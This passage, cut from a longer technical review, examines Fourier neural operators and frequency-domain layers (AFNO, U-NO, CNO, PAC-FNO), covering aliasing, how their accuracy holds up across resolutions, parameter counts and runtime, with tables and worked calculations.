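| Global filter | $Nd + Nd\log N$ | 0.65 | 15 | 0.08 | 1.2 |
| AFNO | $Nd^2/k + Nd\log N$ | 4.2 | 72 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The formulas leave out constant factors. For instance, *FwNet-ECA* (2025) counts the transform and its inverse separately, which doubles the logarithmic term. The table still shows why a standard FNO layer that keeps all modes is impractical inside a transformer. On the larger grid, one layer would need 462 million weights, about five times as many as an entire ViT-B16. The original FNO avoids this by keeping few modes, GFNet by not mixing channels, and AFNO by sharing weights between modes. A module that works directly on the three colour channels also avoids most of these weights, because its matrices are only 3×3.

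Reducing computation in the mixing layers doesn't necessarily reduce it for the whole network. To label every pixel in 1024×1024 street scenes, AFNO's mixing layers took 23.7 billion operations, compared with 129.9 billion for an efficient form of attention. But the complete AFNO network took 440 billion operations, compared with 380.7 billion for the attention network, because most of the operations are in the other layers. AFNO scored 80.9 and attention scored 79.7 on a measure of how well the predicted regions overlap with the correct ones.

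AFNO's extra operations improve classification accuracy. On ImageNet, AFNO reached 80.9% with 15.3 billion operations, while a global filter network with the same number of parameters reached 78.8% with 6.1 billion.

Guibas and colleagues also tested whether image models need high frequencies. They trained networks to fill in missing parts of pictures, then fine-tuned them to label parts of faces from a few examples.

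| Layer | Image quality of filled-in parts, dB | Overlap score on faces |
|---|---|---|
| FNO | 24.80 | 39.3 |
| AFNO, keeping only the lowest 35% of modes | 23.58 | 34.2 |
| AFNO with fixed weights | 25.10 | 44.0 |
| AFNO | 25.69 | 49.5 |

Removing the high modes lowered the overlap score by 15 points. But in the street scenes, removing 75% of the modes during fine-tuning lowered the score only from 80.9 to 80.4. This loss is 0.5 in the paper's table but 0.05 in its text. High frequencies can therefore matter a lot or very little, depending on the task and on when they are removed in training.

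### U-shaped neural operators

*U-NO* (Rahman, Ross and Azizzadenesheli, 2022) keeps the basic FNO layer but changes the grid size from layer to layer. The first half of the network shrinks the grid and adds channels, and the second half reverses this. Skip connections pass each early layer's output directly to the matching late layer, so fine detail doesn't have to pass through the smallest grid.

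In the two-dimensional version, the first three layers shrink each side of the grid to ¾, ⅔ and ½ of its previous length. An input of 64×64 positions with 32 channels becomes 48×48 with 48 channels, then 32×32 with 96, and finally 16×16 with 192. The number of values falls from 131,072 to 49,152, even though each position has six times as many channels. Storing fewer values leaves memory for more layers and weights. On a problem about flow through porous rock, a U-shaped network with 8.2 million parameters needed 166 megabytes of memory per training example, while an FNO with 1.1 million needed 214.

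FNO doesn't always need less memory than a U-shaped network. *Modeling turbulent and self-gravitating fluids with Fourier neural operators* (2025) reports that, in a test on two-dimensional turbulence, FNO needed 13 megabytes and the standard U-shaped network 16, but a U-shaped network that shrinks its grid more aggressively needed only 11. In three dimensions, a U-shaped network needed more memory than the standard FNO.

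Jeon and colleagues later placed FNO, the U-shaped network and AFNO in front of image classifiers to compare them with PAC-FNO. They gave AFNO the same overall structure as FNO, including a filter that removes high frequencies, so their version differs from the token mixer that Guibas and colleagues designed.

Li, Kovachki and colleagues found nearly constant errors across resolutions on the porous rock problem, but they trained and tested a separate network on each grid. Rahman and colleagues trained networks for the same problem on coarse grids and ran them with the same weights on finer ones. The table gives the relative error in per cent.

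| Network | Trained on | Tested on 141×141 | Tested on 211×211 | Tested on 421×421 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNO | the test grid | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| FNO | 85×85 | 7.5 | 14.1 | 23.9 |
| FNO | 211×211 | – | – | 9.6 |
| U-shaped | 85×85 | 4.7 | 6.2 | 8.3 |
| U-shaped | 211×211 | – | – | 4.5 |

An FNO trained on the coarsest grid has about 30 times as much error on the finest grid as an FNO trained on the finest grid. The U-shaped network does better, but it also loses much of its accuracy. Each linear filter treats the frequencies it keeps the same on every grid, so the errors must come from other parts of the network or from how the grids sample the problem.

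## Where do frequency-domain layers stop generalising?

A network built from frequency-domain layers can run on any grid, but its errors can still grow when the grid changes, as they did about thirtyfold for Rahman and colleagues' FNO. The label "resolution-invariant" can refer to any of three properties:

- The network accepts another grid, so the software runs and returns an output.
- The output converges, which means that it approaches one fixed function as the grid becomes finer.
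- The predictions stay accurate at unseen resolutions.

A network that can process images at a new resolution may not be accurate at that resolution. Touvron and colleagues' ResNet-50, trained at 64 pixels, classifies only 13.0% of 448-pixel photographs correctly.

Convergence doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because the output can converge to the wrong function. Suppose the correct output is $f(x)$, and a network trained on eight evenly spaced samples produces $f(x) + 0.5\sin(8\pi x)$. The extra wave is zero at all eight training points, so the training error is zero. On 16 samples, half of the points lie on the wave's peaks and troughs, where the error is 0.5, and sampling more finely doesn't remove the wave.

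### Can anything guarantee accuracy between the training points?

In neural operator research, "zero-shot super-resolution" means predicting accurately on a finer grid than any in the training data. It is largely unrelated to the super-resolution models that sharpen photographs. In *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?*, Subedi and Tewari (2026) prove that no method can achieve it without further assumptions.

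Their proof uses very simple linear operators that agree at every training point but can differ in between. One training example is enough to predict the output perfectly on the training grid. If the test grid is $m$ times as fine and the absolute values of the input functions stay between $a$ and 1, every learning method has a mean squared error of at least

$$\frac{a^2}{4}\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)$$

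for some operator in the family. With $a = 1$ and a grid twice as fine, this is 0.125. More training examples don't help, because none of them contains the missing points.

This is a worst case, because the outputs in the proof can jump arbitrarily from one point to the next, unlike the solutions of many physical equations. Subedi and Tewari therefore also prove a positive result for Hölder continuous outputs, whose values at two points a distance $\delta$ apart differ by at most $c\,\delta^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

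A short calculation shows why this helps. Let the error at the nearest training point be $e$. Between that point and a new one at distance $\delta$, the correct output and the prediction can each change by at most $c\,\delta^{\alpha}$, so the error at the new point is at most

$$e + 2c\,\delta^{\alpha}.$$

When a grid of 64 points becomes twice as fine, the new points are 1/128 away from the old ones. With $\alpha = 1$ and $c = 1$, the extra error is at most 0.016. But if the output can rise from 0 to 1 within one grid step, as happens at a sharp edge in a photograph, $c$ is 64 and the extra error can be as large as 1, which makes the guarantee useless.

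The theorem applies to outputs on a grid, whereas a classifier returns a list of class scores. For a classifier, only the input grid changes, and the relevant property is whether the scores converge as that grid becomes finer. But convergence describes only very fine grids, so it could ensure similar scores for 448- and 896-pixel versions of a photograph and still allow very different scores at 32 pixels.

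### How squaring a cosine creates a false wave

Even when the linear filter treats two grids alike, the nonlinear function after it may not. Bartolucci, de Bézenac and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Equivalent Neural Operators*, use squaring as an example. Squaring a cosine of $k$ cycles gives

$$\cos^2(2\pi kx) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cos(2\pi\cdot 2k\,x),$$

a constant plus a wave of twice the frequency. For three cycles, the new wave has six. A row of eight samples can represent at most four cycles, so the six-cycle wave folds back to 8 − 6 = 2 cycles. The samples show this directly:

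| | Eight samples |
|---|---|
| Cosine with three cycles | 1, −0.71, 0, 0.71, −1, 0.71, 0, −0.71 |
| Its square | 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| ½ plus half a cosine with two cycles | 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 |

Sixteen samples are enough to represent the six-cycle wave at its true frequency, so the next layer receives different waves on the two grids. Suppose it uses the blur weights from the earlier example, which are 1 for the constant, 0.5 for two cycles and 0 above four cycles. On eight samples, its output is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\cos(4\pi x)$. On 16 samples, the filter removes the six-cycle wave and the output is a constant $\tfrac12$, even though the picture and the weights are the same.

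Averaging over the whole image doesn't always remove the difference. A cosine with four cycles alternates between 1 and −1 when sampled eight times, so the average of its squared values is 1. When sampled 16 times, it repeats the values 1, 0, −1, 0, and the average of the squares is ½. A classifier that pools over the image can therefore receive different numbers on the two grids.

ReLU creates infinitely many frequencies. For example, applying it to a three-cycle cosine adds waves of 6, 12 and 18 cycles with strengths of 0.21, 0.04 and 0.02, followed by ever weaker ones. No finite grid can represent them all, and *Spectral Neural Operators* (2022) analyses the error this causes for ReLU. The paper also tests an FNO trained on inputs with 21 points. The FNO's relative error was larger on finer grids, which the paper attributes to a systematic bias caused by aliasing.

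### A finer grid around the nonlinear function

Aliasing from a nonlinear function becomes much weaker if the network computes the function on a finer grid. Raonić, Molinaro and colleagues (2023), in *Convolutional Neural Operators for robust and accurate learning of PDEs*, build a network, the CNO, around this idea. Each activation layer has three steps:

1. Interpolate the features to a finer grid.
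2. Apply the nonlinear function there.
3. Remove the frequencies that the original grid can't represent, and return to that grid.

In the squaring example, the features go from eight samples to 16, where the six-cycle wave appears correctly. The filter then removes this wave, leaving eight samples with the constant value ½ and no false coarse wave. With ReLU, the false two-cycle wave has a strength of 0.25 if the function acts on the eight samples directly, and 0.03 if it acts on 16. Doubling the grid therefore removes most of the aliasing, but not all. In two dimensions, it also means applying the function at four times as many positions.

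The rest of the CNO resembles an ordinary U-shaped convolutional network with small pixel kernels, so the CNO is a neural operator without frequency-domain weights. The pixel kernels work because the network's internal grid is fixed. An input of another size must first be interpolated to the training size, and the output is then interpolated back, as Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025) explain in *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*. Interpolating the input is the same idea as resize-and-feed.

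Bartolucci and colleagues define the goal of such designs as a representation-equivalent neural operator, which has no aliasing error under any sampling scheme that can represent its input and output functions. For an operation $U$ on continuous functions and its discrete version $u$, which acts on samples, the aliasing error is the difference between the output of $U$ and the function obtained by sampling the input, applying $u$ and interpolating the result.

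Squaring meets this standard if the output grid is twice as fine as the input grid. Raonić and colleagues prove that the CNO meets it too, but they assume that the finer grid can hold every frequency the nonlinear function creates, which no finite grid can do for ReLU. *Discretization Error of Fourier Neural Operators* (Trautner, Lanthaler and Stuart, 2024) therefore describes CNOs as reducing aliasing rather than eliminating it.

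Raonić and colleagues trained three networks on turbulent flow on 64×64 grids and ran them at unseen resolutions. The CNO's error stayed constant. The FNO's error rose by up to 25% on coarser grids and about 10% on finer ones, and an ordinary U-shaped network's error rose by up to a factor of three. At the training resolution, the errors were 2.8% for the CNO, 3.6% for the FNO and 3.5% for the U-shaped network, so the FNO's increase was modest, at less than one percentage point.

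### How quickly does an FNO's output converge?

For smooth inputs, an FNO's output converges quickly as the grid becomes finer. Trautner and colleagues split the total error into two parts. The discretisation error is the difference between the FNO as a formula for continuous functions and the version that a computer runs on a grid. The model error is the difference between that formula and the correct answer. For a grid with $N$ points per side, they prove that

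$$\text{discretisation error} \le C\,N^{-s},$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $N$, and $s$ measures the smoothness of the input through the speed at which its high frequencies fade. With $s = 2$, doubling the number of points per side divides the bound by four. With $s = 1$, it would only halve it.

The proof requires a smooth activation function, a fixed number of modes below the grid's Nyquist limit and, for two-dimensional inputs, $s$ greater than 1. The theorem does not cover FNOs that keep every mode, such as PAC-FNO, because their number of modes changes with the grid.

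Photographs probably fall outside it as well, because many contain sharp edges, and a function with a sharp jump has a smoothness of only about 0.5. At that smoothness, doubling the grid would reduce the error by only about 30%. Trautner and colleagues included such rough inputs in experiments with random weights on grids from 32×32 to 2048×2048, and the error fell at about the predicted rate.

Two common design choices slowed convergence even for smooth inputs:

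- ReLU limited the benefit of smoothness to about $s = 1.5$, because its output has a kink. GELU, a smooth alternative, had no such limit.
- Position coordinates from 0 to 1, which many FNOs receive as extra channels, kept the rate below $s = 1$. They jump from 1 back to 0 where the Fourier transform joins the grid's edges. Sine and cosine coordinates avoid the jump.

In another experiment, they trained an FNO to compute the gradient of a function, which is rougher than the function itself. The discretisation error fell as the grid became finer, as the theory predicts for the smooth input. But the predicted gradients were visibly smoother than the correct ones, so the output converged to the wrong answer.

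### The "false promise" tests

Sakarvadia and colleagues provide the most systematic test of FNOs at unseen resolutions. Their test problems are flow through a porous material, the one-dimensional Burgers equation for fluid motion, and two-dimensional turbulent flow. Changing the resolution normally alters both the number of samples and the range of frequencies in the data, so they also change each separately.

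One experiment with Fourier neural operators (FNOs) used porous-flow data with all frequencies above eight cycles removed, stored on grids of 16, 32, 64 and 128 points per side so that only the number of samples changed. All four grids can represent the remaining waves, but FNOs trained on one grid made larger errors on the others. Their predictions also contained energy above eight cycles, which was absent from the training and test inputs.

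One experiment changed only the frequencies, keeping the grid at 128 points and removing everything above 8, 16, 32 or 64 cycles. Errors grew as the test data became less like the training data, whether it contained more high frequencies or fewer. Resize-and-feed, which interpolates each image to the training resolution, also keeps the grid fixed while the amount of fine detail varies. A Fourier neural operator (FNO) then receives the grid size it was trained on, but interpolation does not restore the range of frequencies in its training data.

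The next table shows the complete change of resolution for porous flow. The values are mean squared errors in units of 10⁻⁴, averaged over three training runs.

| Trained on | Tested on 16 | Tested on 32 | Tested on 64 | Tested on 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.6 | 6.8 | 12 | 20 |
| 32 | 8.2 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| 64 | 14 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 6.4 |
| 128 | 18 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

On each test grid, the network trained on that grid has the lowest error. On 128 points, the network trained on 16 points has 7.4 times the squared error of the network trained on 128, so its typical error is about 2.7 times as large. Accuracy falls gradually, however. On 64 points, the network trained on 128 points does only 19% worse than the one trained on 64. According to the paper's text, losses vary by factors of 1, 2 and 10 for the three problems, but in this table they vary about sevenfold for the problem with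 the stated factor of 1.

The title therefore overstates the result somewhat. The extra error may be acceptable for small changes of grid, but the tests are strong evidence against assuming that an FNO will stay accurate under large ones. The evidence is stronger because the pattern was the same with three ways of shrinking the data and on several kinds of processor.

### Why the proposed fixes fall short

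Sakarvadia and colleagues tried several remedies. Replacing the FNO's activation with the three-step version from the CNO didn't solve the problem, so aliasing from nonlinear functions can't be the whole explanation. They count any false energy in the predicted spectrum as aliasing, not only high frequencies folded into low ones.

Changing the number of modes the FNO keeps and adding a penalty for predictions that violate the physical equation also didn't help. Networks trained with this penalty were always less accurate than those trained on data alone, and the smallest penalty reduced accuracy the least.

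The CNO and CROP, a method that converts all inputs to one fixed set of frequencies, were accurate within the range they had learned. When trained on 16 points, the CNO reproduced the correct spectrum up to eight cycles and predicted almost nothing above that. Raonić and colleagues found that the CNO's error stayed constant, but they tested it on turbulent flow, where most of the energy is at low frequencies. Sakarvadia and colleagues also found that the CNO and CROP had lower average errors on turbulent flow than the FNO, even when the FNO was trained at several resolutions. On porous flow, both had higher errors.

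The two groups therefore disagree mainly about what a network should do with detail it never learned. Averaging the error over all points favours a network that gets the strong low frequencies right and leaves out the rest, while comparing spectra penalises the missing detail. Neither measure is decisive for classification, because weak high frequencies can identify the class.

Networks can sometimes handle slightly higher frequencies than those in their training data. Raonić and colleagues trained networks to solve the Poisson equation for sources with up to 16 spatial frequencies per direction, then tested them with up to 20. The CNO's error rose from 0.21% to 0.27%, and the FNO's from 5.0% to 7.1%. The 64×64 training grid can represent all of these frequencies. Both results are consistent with accuracy falling gradually outside the training range.

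Moving the pattern caused more trouble. When a smooth bump drifting across the grid started in a region not used in training, the FNO's error rose from 0.28% to 3.9%, and the CNO's from 0.24% to 0.46%. Shifting the Fourier filter's input only shifts its output, with wrap-around at the edges, so the filter itself isn't the cause. Raonić and colleagues' FNO also receives position coordinates, which let it learn different responses for different places. An object's position shouldn't change its class, so giving a classifier these coordinates is risky.

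### Training on several resolutions

Sakarvadia and colleagues improved the accuracy of FNOs across all four test resolutions by including all four in the training data. When they trained on only two, accuracy improved at those two but not consistently at the others.

Most of the training data can be low-resolution, which reduces the computation needed. In the mix that needed the least computation, 90% of the examples had the lowest resolution. The paper lists the shares as 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 1.9, but the reported data sizes for the two-dimensional problems fit 0.9, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02.

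| Problem | Data, finest grid only | Data, mixed grids | Training, finest grid only | Training, mixed grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porous flow | 0.54 GB | 0.02 GB | 0.33 hours | 0.05 hours |
| Burgers equation | 0.34 GB | 0.005 GB | 6.03 hours | 5.8 hours |
| Turbulent flow | 0.96 GB | 0.04 GB | 21.9 hours | 9.6 hours |

Trautner and colleagues also save time with coarse data, but they move to finer grids as training progresses. They start on a 32×32 grid and double the resolution, up to 128×128, each time the validation error has not improved for 40 passes through the data. Early in training, the model error is so large that a finer grid would be wasted.

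Subedi and Tewari object that training at several resolutions gives up the original goal, because the network has seen the fine data. Their paper is the closest thing to a theoretical response to Sakarvadia and colleagues, and it supports the negative finding. Subedi and Tewari also explain why other researchers have reported success. Predictions between the training points can be accurate if outputs are smooth and the grids are close enough.

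The objection matters less for image classifiers, because large labelled photographs are readily available and shrinking them takes almost no computation, whereas a fine physical simulation can take a lot. It matters more whether a classifier trained at several sizes also works at sizes in between. Wang and colleagues' ordinary convolutional network did, so this doesn't require a frequency-domain layer. Jeon and colleagues tested at 56 and 112 pixels, which lie between training sizes, and at 28 pixels, which is just below the smallest.

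### What changes when the data are images?

Images have sharper edges than most of these physical functions, and an ordinary pixel kernel can handle an edge consistently across resolutions. In *A neural operator view on U-Nets for inverse imaging problems*, Auras, Burger and colleagues (2026) compare ordinary and Fourier-based U-shaped networks on computed tomography, which reconstructs a cross-section of an object from X-ray measurements. The networks improve a crude reconstruction made from measurements over a limited range of angles. They trained the networks for one resolution and tested them at others. The ordinary network coped better than they had expected, although the task was reconstruction, not classification.

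They point out that a pixel kernel should cover more pixels as resolution increases if it approximates an average over a region, because otherwise the region shrinks, but should stay small if it approximates a derivative. For example, the kernel that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour outputs 1 at a sharp step from 0 to 1, at any resolution. Stretching that kernel over more pixels would only blur the edge. This could explain why the ordinary network did well in tomography but badly on turbulent flow, although the two studies also differ in their networks and training.

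A consistent response at each edge is more useful for reconstruction than for classification. In a row of 32 pixels, the step gives one response of 1 and 31 zeros, so the average is 1/32. In a row of 64, the average is 1/64, so a classifier that averages responses over the image receives half the signal from the same edge. Success in reconstruction is therefore weak evidence about classification at unseen sizes. Kabri and colleagues tested classification at unseen sizes and found that their converted frequency filters were less accurate than resizing the input.

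Classification may still tolerate errors better than predicting a fluid's flow does. A classifier is right as long as the correct class scores highest, so many small errors in its features don't change the result. But a Fourier module placed in front of an existing classifier passes its output to a network that can be sensitive to false detail, as ConvNeXt-Tiny was to the hard edges of blocky enlargement. If the module adds high-frequency energy of the kind Sakarvadia and colleagues observed, it could affect the backbone similarly unless the two were trained together.

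### Does consistency across grids help with corruptions?

Theorems about sampling an image on different grids compare two sets of samples from the same function, whereas fog changes the function. A perfectly resolution-invariant network would be guaranteed to treat a foggy scene the same way at different sizes, but not to give it the same label as the clear scene.

Sensor noise causes a different problem because it comes from the pixels rather than the scene. A finer grid adds new, independent noise instead of showing the old noise in more detail, so the output has no smooth function to converge to. A filter that keeps waves of up to 12 cycles in each direction has 25 × 25 = 625 modes. If every pixel has independent noise of the same strength, the filter's effect on that noise depends strongly on the grid.

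| Image size | Modes in the image | Share of noise energy that passes | Share of noise amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224×224 | 50,176 | 1.2% | 11% |
| 64×64 | 4,096 | 15% | 39% |
| 32×32 | 1,024 | 61% | 78% |

The same filter thus removes nearly all the noise from a large image but little from a small one. Even in the large image, noise at every frequency can bypass the filter through the FNO layer's pointwise path. A layer that keeps all modes doesn't automatically filter out noise at any image size, so it has to learn which frequencies to weaken.

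Anti-aliased downsampling, which blurs a network's features before halving the grid, should help with some corruptions for a similar reason. Taking every second value in both directions leaves the amplitude of independent noise unchanged. Blurring first with the kernel ¼, ½, ¼ in both directions reduces that amplitude to 37.5%, while a wave of 10 cycles across a 224-pixel grid keeps 98% of its amplitude. But fog's broad patterns also pass through the blur, and Yin and colleagues' much stronger low-pass filter lowered accuracy in fog. Ordinary networks can also learn to blur their own features, so the gain from a fixed blur may be smaller than this calculation suggests.

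Comparisons on ImageNet-C have to control for training, because the training recipe can matter far more than the type of layer. Rao and colleagues' small global filter network had almost the same mean corruption error as DeiT-S, whereas AugMix and DeepAugment together lowered a ResNet-50's by 23.1 points. If only the frequency-domain network were trained with such data augmentation, readers could credit its layers with an improvement that came almost entirely from the augmentation.

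## How does PAC-FNO handle both problems in one module?

PAC-FNO converts an image at or below the target resolution into a three-channel array at the target resolution, which the backbone then classifies. It differs from a standard Fourier neural operator (FNO) mainly in that its filters have weights for every frequency the image can contain, and several filters process the same image in parallel.

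A standard FNO discards high frequencies. *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* (2025) justifies this for physical systems, where low frequencies usually carry most of the structure and high ones mainly noise or local fluctuations. Jeon and colleagues argue that photographs are different, because fine detail can distinguish one type of bird or car from another. Their all-component block, or AC-FNO block, keeps every frequency.

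### A 64-pixel image, step by step

If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the input to a block, its output is

$$h_\ell = \sigma\Big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\chi(R_\theta \odot \mathcal{F}(h_{\ell-1}))\big) + \psi(h_{\ell-1}W)\Big).$$

For a colour image of 64×64 pixels and a target resolution of 224×224, the calculation has six steps:

1. The Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ turns each colour channel into 64×64 coefficients, for waves of up to 32 cycles across the image in each direction.
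2. The learned filter $R_\theta$ multiplies the three coefficients of each wave, one per colour, by a 3×3 matrix of complex numbers. Each wave has its own matrix.
3. Zero-padding, written $\chi$, extends the spectrum to 224×224 coefficients by adding zeros for all waves above 32 cycles.
4. The inverse transform $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ produces a smooth image of 224×224 pixels.
5. On a second path, a 1×1 convolution $W$ mixes the three colours at each original pixel, and an interpolation $\psi$ enlarges the result to 224×224.
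6. The block adds the two images and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to every value.

An image that already has the target size needs neither padding nor interpolation.

The module has $m$ parallel branches, and each branch is a chain of $n$ blocks. For ConvNeXt-Tiny, Jeon and colleagues use four branches of two blocks. The first block in each branch presumably does the enlarging, so the second works on a 224×224 grid. A linear layer then combines the outputs of the branches, and batch normalisation rescales the result:

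$$h_f = \mathrm{BN}\big(\mathrm{Linear}(h_n^1, h_n^2, \dots, h_n^m)\big).$$

With four branches, the linear layer reduces 12 channels to three at each pixel. The output $h_f$ has the shape of an ordinary colour image, so the backbone needs no new input layer.

The batch normalisation layer stores one mean and one standard deviation per channel for all input sizes. Resolution Switchable Networks, whose internal grids and apparent object sizes change with the input, need separate values for each size. PAC-FNO's output always has the same size, so its statistics should vary less.

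The equation leaves out how the Fourier transforms are scaled. By default, PyTorch's forward transform adds up the pixel values, and its inverse transform divides by the number of pixels. A uniform 64×64 image with a brightness of 1 has a zero-frequency coefficient of 4,096. After padding to 224×224, the inverse transform divides this by 50,176, which leaves a brightness of only 0.08. The software therefore has to multiply by 12.25 or use a different scaling convention. Without a correction, the Fourier path would contribute far less for small images than for large ones.

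### Enlarging first gives the same result

With the correct scaling, the order of filtering and enlarging doesn't matter in the first block. Let $T$ be trigonometric interpolation to the target size. Then

$$\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\chi(R_\theta \odot \mathcal{F}(h))\big) = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(R_\theta \odot \mathcal{F}(Th)\big).$$

On the left, the block filters the 64-pixel image and then adds zeros to its spectrum. On the right, it adds the zeros first, so the filter's extra weights multiply only zeros. The second path works the same way, because mixing colours and interpolating also give the same result in either order: $\psi(hW) = \psi(h)W$.

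PAC-FNO is therefore equivalent to enlarging the image in two ways and running a fixed 224-pixel network on both copies. Accepting small images directly does not make it more accurate than a similar network that receives enlarged images. Any improvement over resize-and-feed must come from the learned weights, the training or better interpolation. This agrees with Kabri and colleagues' finding that interpolating the input worked at least as well as adapting the network's filters.

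Enlarging the image first also means that a small input doesn't reduce the backbone's computation. A 28×28 image has one sixty-fourth as many pixels as a 224×224 image, but ConvNeXt-Tiny performs the same number of operations on both.

### One filter for all sizes

Because the filter assigns its weights by cycles per image, smaller images use only its low-frequency part.

| Input size | Highest frequency, cycles | Numbers used per filter | Share of the filter |
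|---|---|---|---|
| 32 px | 16 | 9,792 | 2% |
| 64 px | 32 | 38,016 | 8% |
| 128 px | 64 | 149,760 | 33% |
| 224 px | 112 | 455,616 | 100% |

Every wave in a 28-, 56- or 112-pixel image also occurs in the larger training images, so the module uses no untrained weights at these unseen resolutions.

Sharing weights also limits what the filter can do for small images. Shrinking an image usually weakens the highest frequencies the smaller image can still represent, and a filter could amplify them to compensate. But the same weights would also amplify those frequencies in full-size images, where nothing had weakened them, so the trained weights have to be a compromise between the sizes.

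Corruptions require a similar compromise because the filter's weights are the same for every image. In the earlier example of Gaussian blur, a wave of 28 cycles kept only 29% of its strength. A weight of 3.4 would restore it, but would more than triple the strength of the same wave in a sharp image. Only the nonlinear functions let the module respond differently to foggy and clear images, and they act separately on each of a few channels.

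### Where the 3.65 million parameters come from

The number of parameters follows almost entirely from the filters. For a real-valued image, the coefficient at frequency $-k$ is the complex conjugate of the one at $k$, so software needs to store only half the spectrum. For a 224-pixel image, this half has 224×113 coefficients. One filter therefore contains

$$3 \times 3 \times 224 \times 113 = 227{,}808$$

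complex weights, or 455,616 real numbers. Multiplying by the number of blocks reproduces the totals that Jeon and colleagues report.

| Backbone | Target side, px | Blocks | Calculated filter parameters | Reported parameters | Share of backbone's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 224 | 2 | 911,232 | 0.91 million | 7.8% |
| ViT-B16 | 224 | 2 | 911,232 | 0.91 million | 1.1% |
| Inception-V3 | 299 | 2 | 1,614,600 | 1.61 million | 5.9% |
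| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 224 | 8 | 3,644,928 | 3.65 million | 12.8% |

The colour-mixing, linear and normalisation layers add just over a hundred parameters, which raises the rounded ConvNeXt-Tiny total from 3.64 million to 3.65 million.

The match also shows that all input sizes share one filter, because separate filters for 32, 64, 128 and 224 pixels would give a two-block module 1.31 million parameters.

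For a target image with sides of $S$ pixels, where $S$ is even, each filter has $9S^2 + 18S$ real numbers, so doubling the side length almost quadruples the module's size. With eight blocks, the module would need 14.5 million parameters for a target of 448 pixels, about half as many as ConvNeXt-Tiny, and 75.6 million for a target of 1,024 pixels. The number of weights in a convolutional backbone doesn't grow with image size, so PAC-FNO is a small addition only at modest resolutions.

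The module stays this small because it has only three channels. A standard FNO first expands its input to many more channels, as *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* describes. With 32 channels and all frequencies kept at 224 pixels, a single block would have about 52 million parameters.

The reported parameter counts for the specialised datasets are less consistent. Jeon and colleagues report 3.65 million for all five, which is the count for eight blocks, but they list eight blocks only for cars. The four blocks listed for pets would give 1.82 million parameters, and the two listed for flowers, aircraft and food would give 0.91 million. Either the parameter counts or the listed settings must be wrong.

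### Few operations, twice the running time

Jeon and colleagues infer from the small number of parameters in PAC-FNO that it adds little computation. In their own measurements, on a machine with RTX A5000 and A6000 graphics cards, it adds few operations but roughly doubles the running time. ConvNeXt-Tiny takes 8.96 billion operations and 0.006 seconds alone, and 8.98 billion operations and 0.013 seconds with PAC-FNO. The figures are the same for inputs of 28, 56, 112 and 224 pixels.

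The count of 8.98 billion probably omits the Fourier transforms. Eight blocks with three channels each need 48 transforms, counting both forward and inverse. At about two million operations each, the transforms total nearly 0.1 billion, several times the reported increase of 0.02 billion. But they would add only about 1% to the backbone's arithmetic, which isn't enough to explain why the running time doubles.

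Memory traffic is a more likely cause. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in *TurboFNO* that ordinary software runs the Fourier transform, filtering, multiplication, padding and inverse transform as separate steps on the graphics card. Each step writes its result to memory, and the next reads it back. Starting many small steps also takes time. Their software combines the steps and outperforms the usual PyTorch version by up to 150% on an A100 graphics card.

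PAC-FNO would probably gain less from this software than a standard FNO would. For two-dimensional data, combining the steps gave Wu and colleagues a further gain of only 3% to 5% over their other optimisations. Those optimisations mostly avoid work on frequencies that a standard FNO discards, but PAC-FNO keeps all frequencies. An implementation of PAC-FNO could still skip the zeros that the model adds to the spectra of small images.

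If the system takes 0.013 seconds per image, it could still keep up with a camera recording 30 frames per second. It also adds far less delay than enlarging the image with DRPN, which takes at least 0.15 seconds in the same comparison.

### Two training stages

A new module with random weights would distort the image so much that a trained backbone could hardly classify it. Jeon and colleagues therefore first train the module and the backbone together, using only images at the target resolution, until the combined network is about as accurate as the original backbone.

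The second stage keeps the full-size images and adds images of 32, 64 and 128 pixels. Both stages use cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class.

The paper describes the second stage in two conflicting ways. Its main text refers to fine-tuning the combined model, but its Algorithm 1 updates only the module's parameters. In their conference talk slides, Jeon and colleagues state that they freeze the backbone in this stage, which supports the algorithm's version.

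The second stage also lowers the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, so each step makes only a small adjustment. For ImageNet, the rate falls from 0.001 to 0.000001 with three of the backbones, and from 0.0002 to 0.000002 with ConvNeXt-Tiny.

Freezing the backbone saves less computation here than in Touvron and colleagues' method, which retrains only the last layers of a network. PAC-FNO comes before the backbone, so gradients have to pass back through the whole backbone to reach it. Freezing saves only the computation of gradients for the backbone's own weights, usually about a third of the computation in a training step. Every image also passes through the backbone at the target resolution, so training on small images takes about as long as training on large ones.

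PAC-FNO is not a pure plug-in, because its first training stage changes the backbone, although the second keeps it frozen. A user who also needs the original classifier has to store both versions. URIE, the restoration network trained for recognition, leaves the classifier unchanged.

Neither stage in Algorithm 1 includes images with added fog, noise or other corruptions. Jeon and colleagues write that parallel blocks give the module more capacity to learn different input variations, but the algorithm varies only the resolution. Any improvement on corrupted images must come from training on clean images of several sizes or from the architecture itself.

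### Does keeping every frequency help?

Jeon and colleagues test this by adding a low-pass or high-pass filter to the module. Their table's headings are 32, 64, 128 and 224 pixels, but the unfiltered module's results on clean and foggy images match those given elsewhere in the paper for 28, 56, 112 and 224 pixels. The table below uses these corrected sizes and gives ConvNeXt-Tiny's top-1 accuracy in per cent.

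| Frequencies in the module | Clean, 28 / 56 / 112 / 224 px | Fog, 28 / 56 / 112 / 224 px |
|---|---|---|
| Low only | 53.5 / 71.4 / 78.7 / 79.0 | 18.0 / 41.7 / 52.4 / 54.4 |
| High only | 21.6 / 49.4 / 68.2 / 74.8 | 5.9 / 23.0 / 43.2 / 50.2 |
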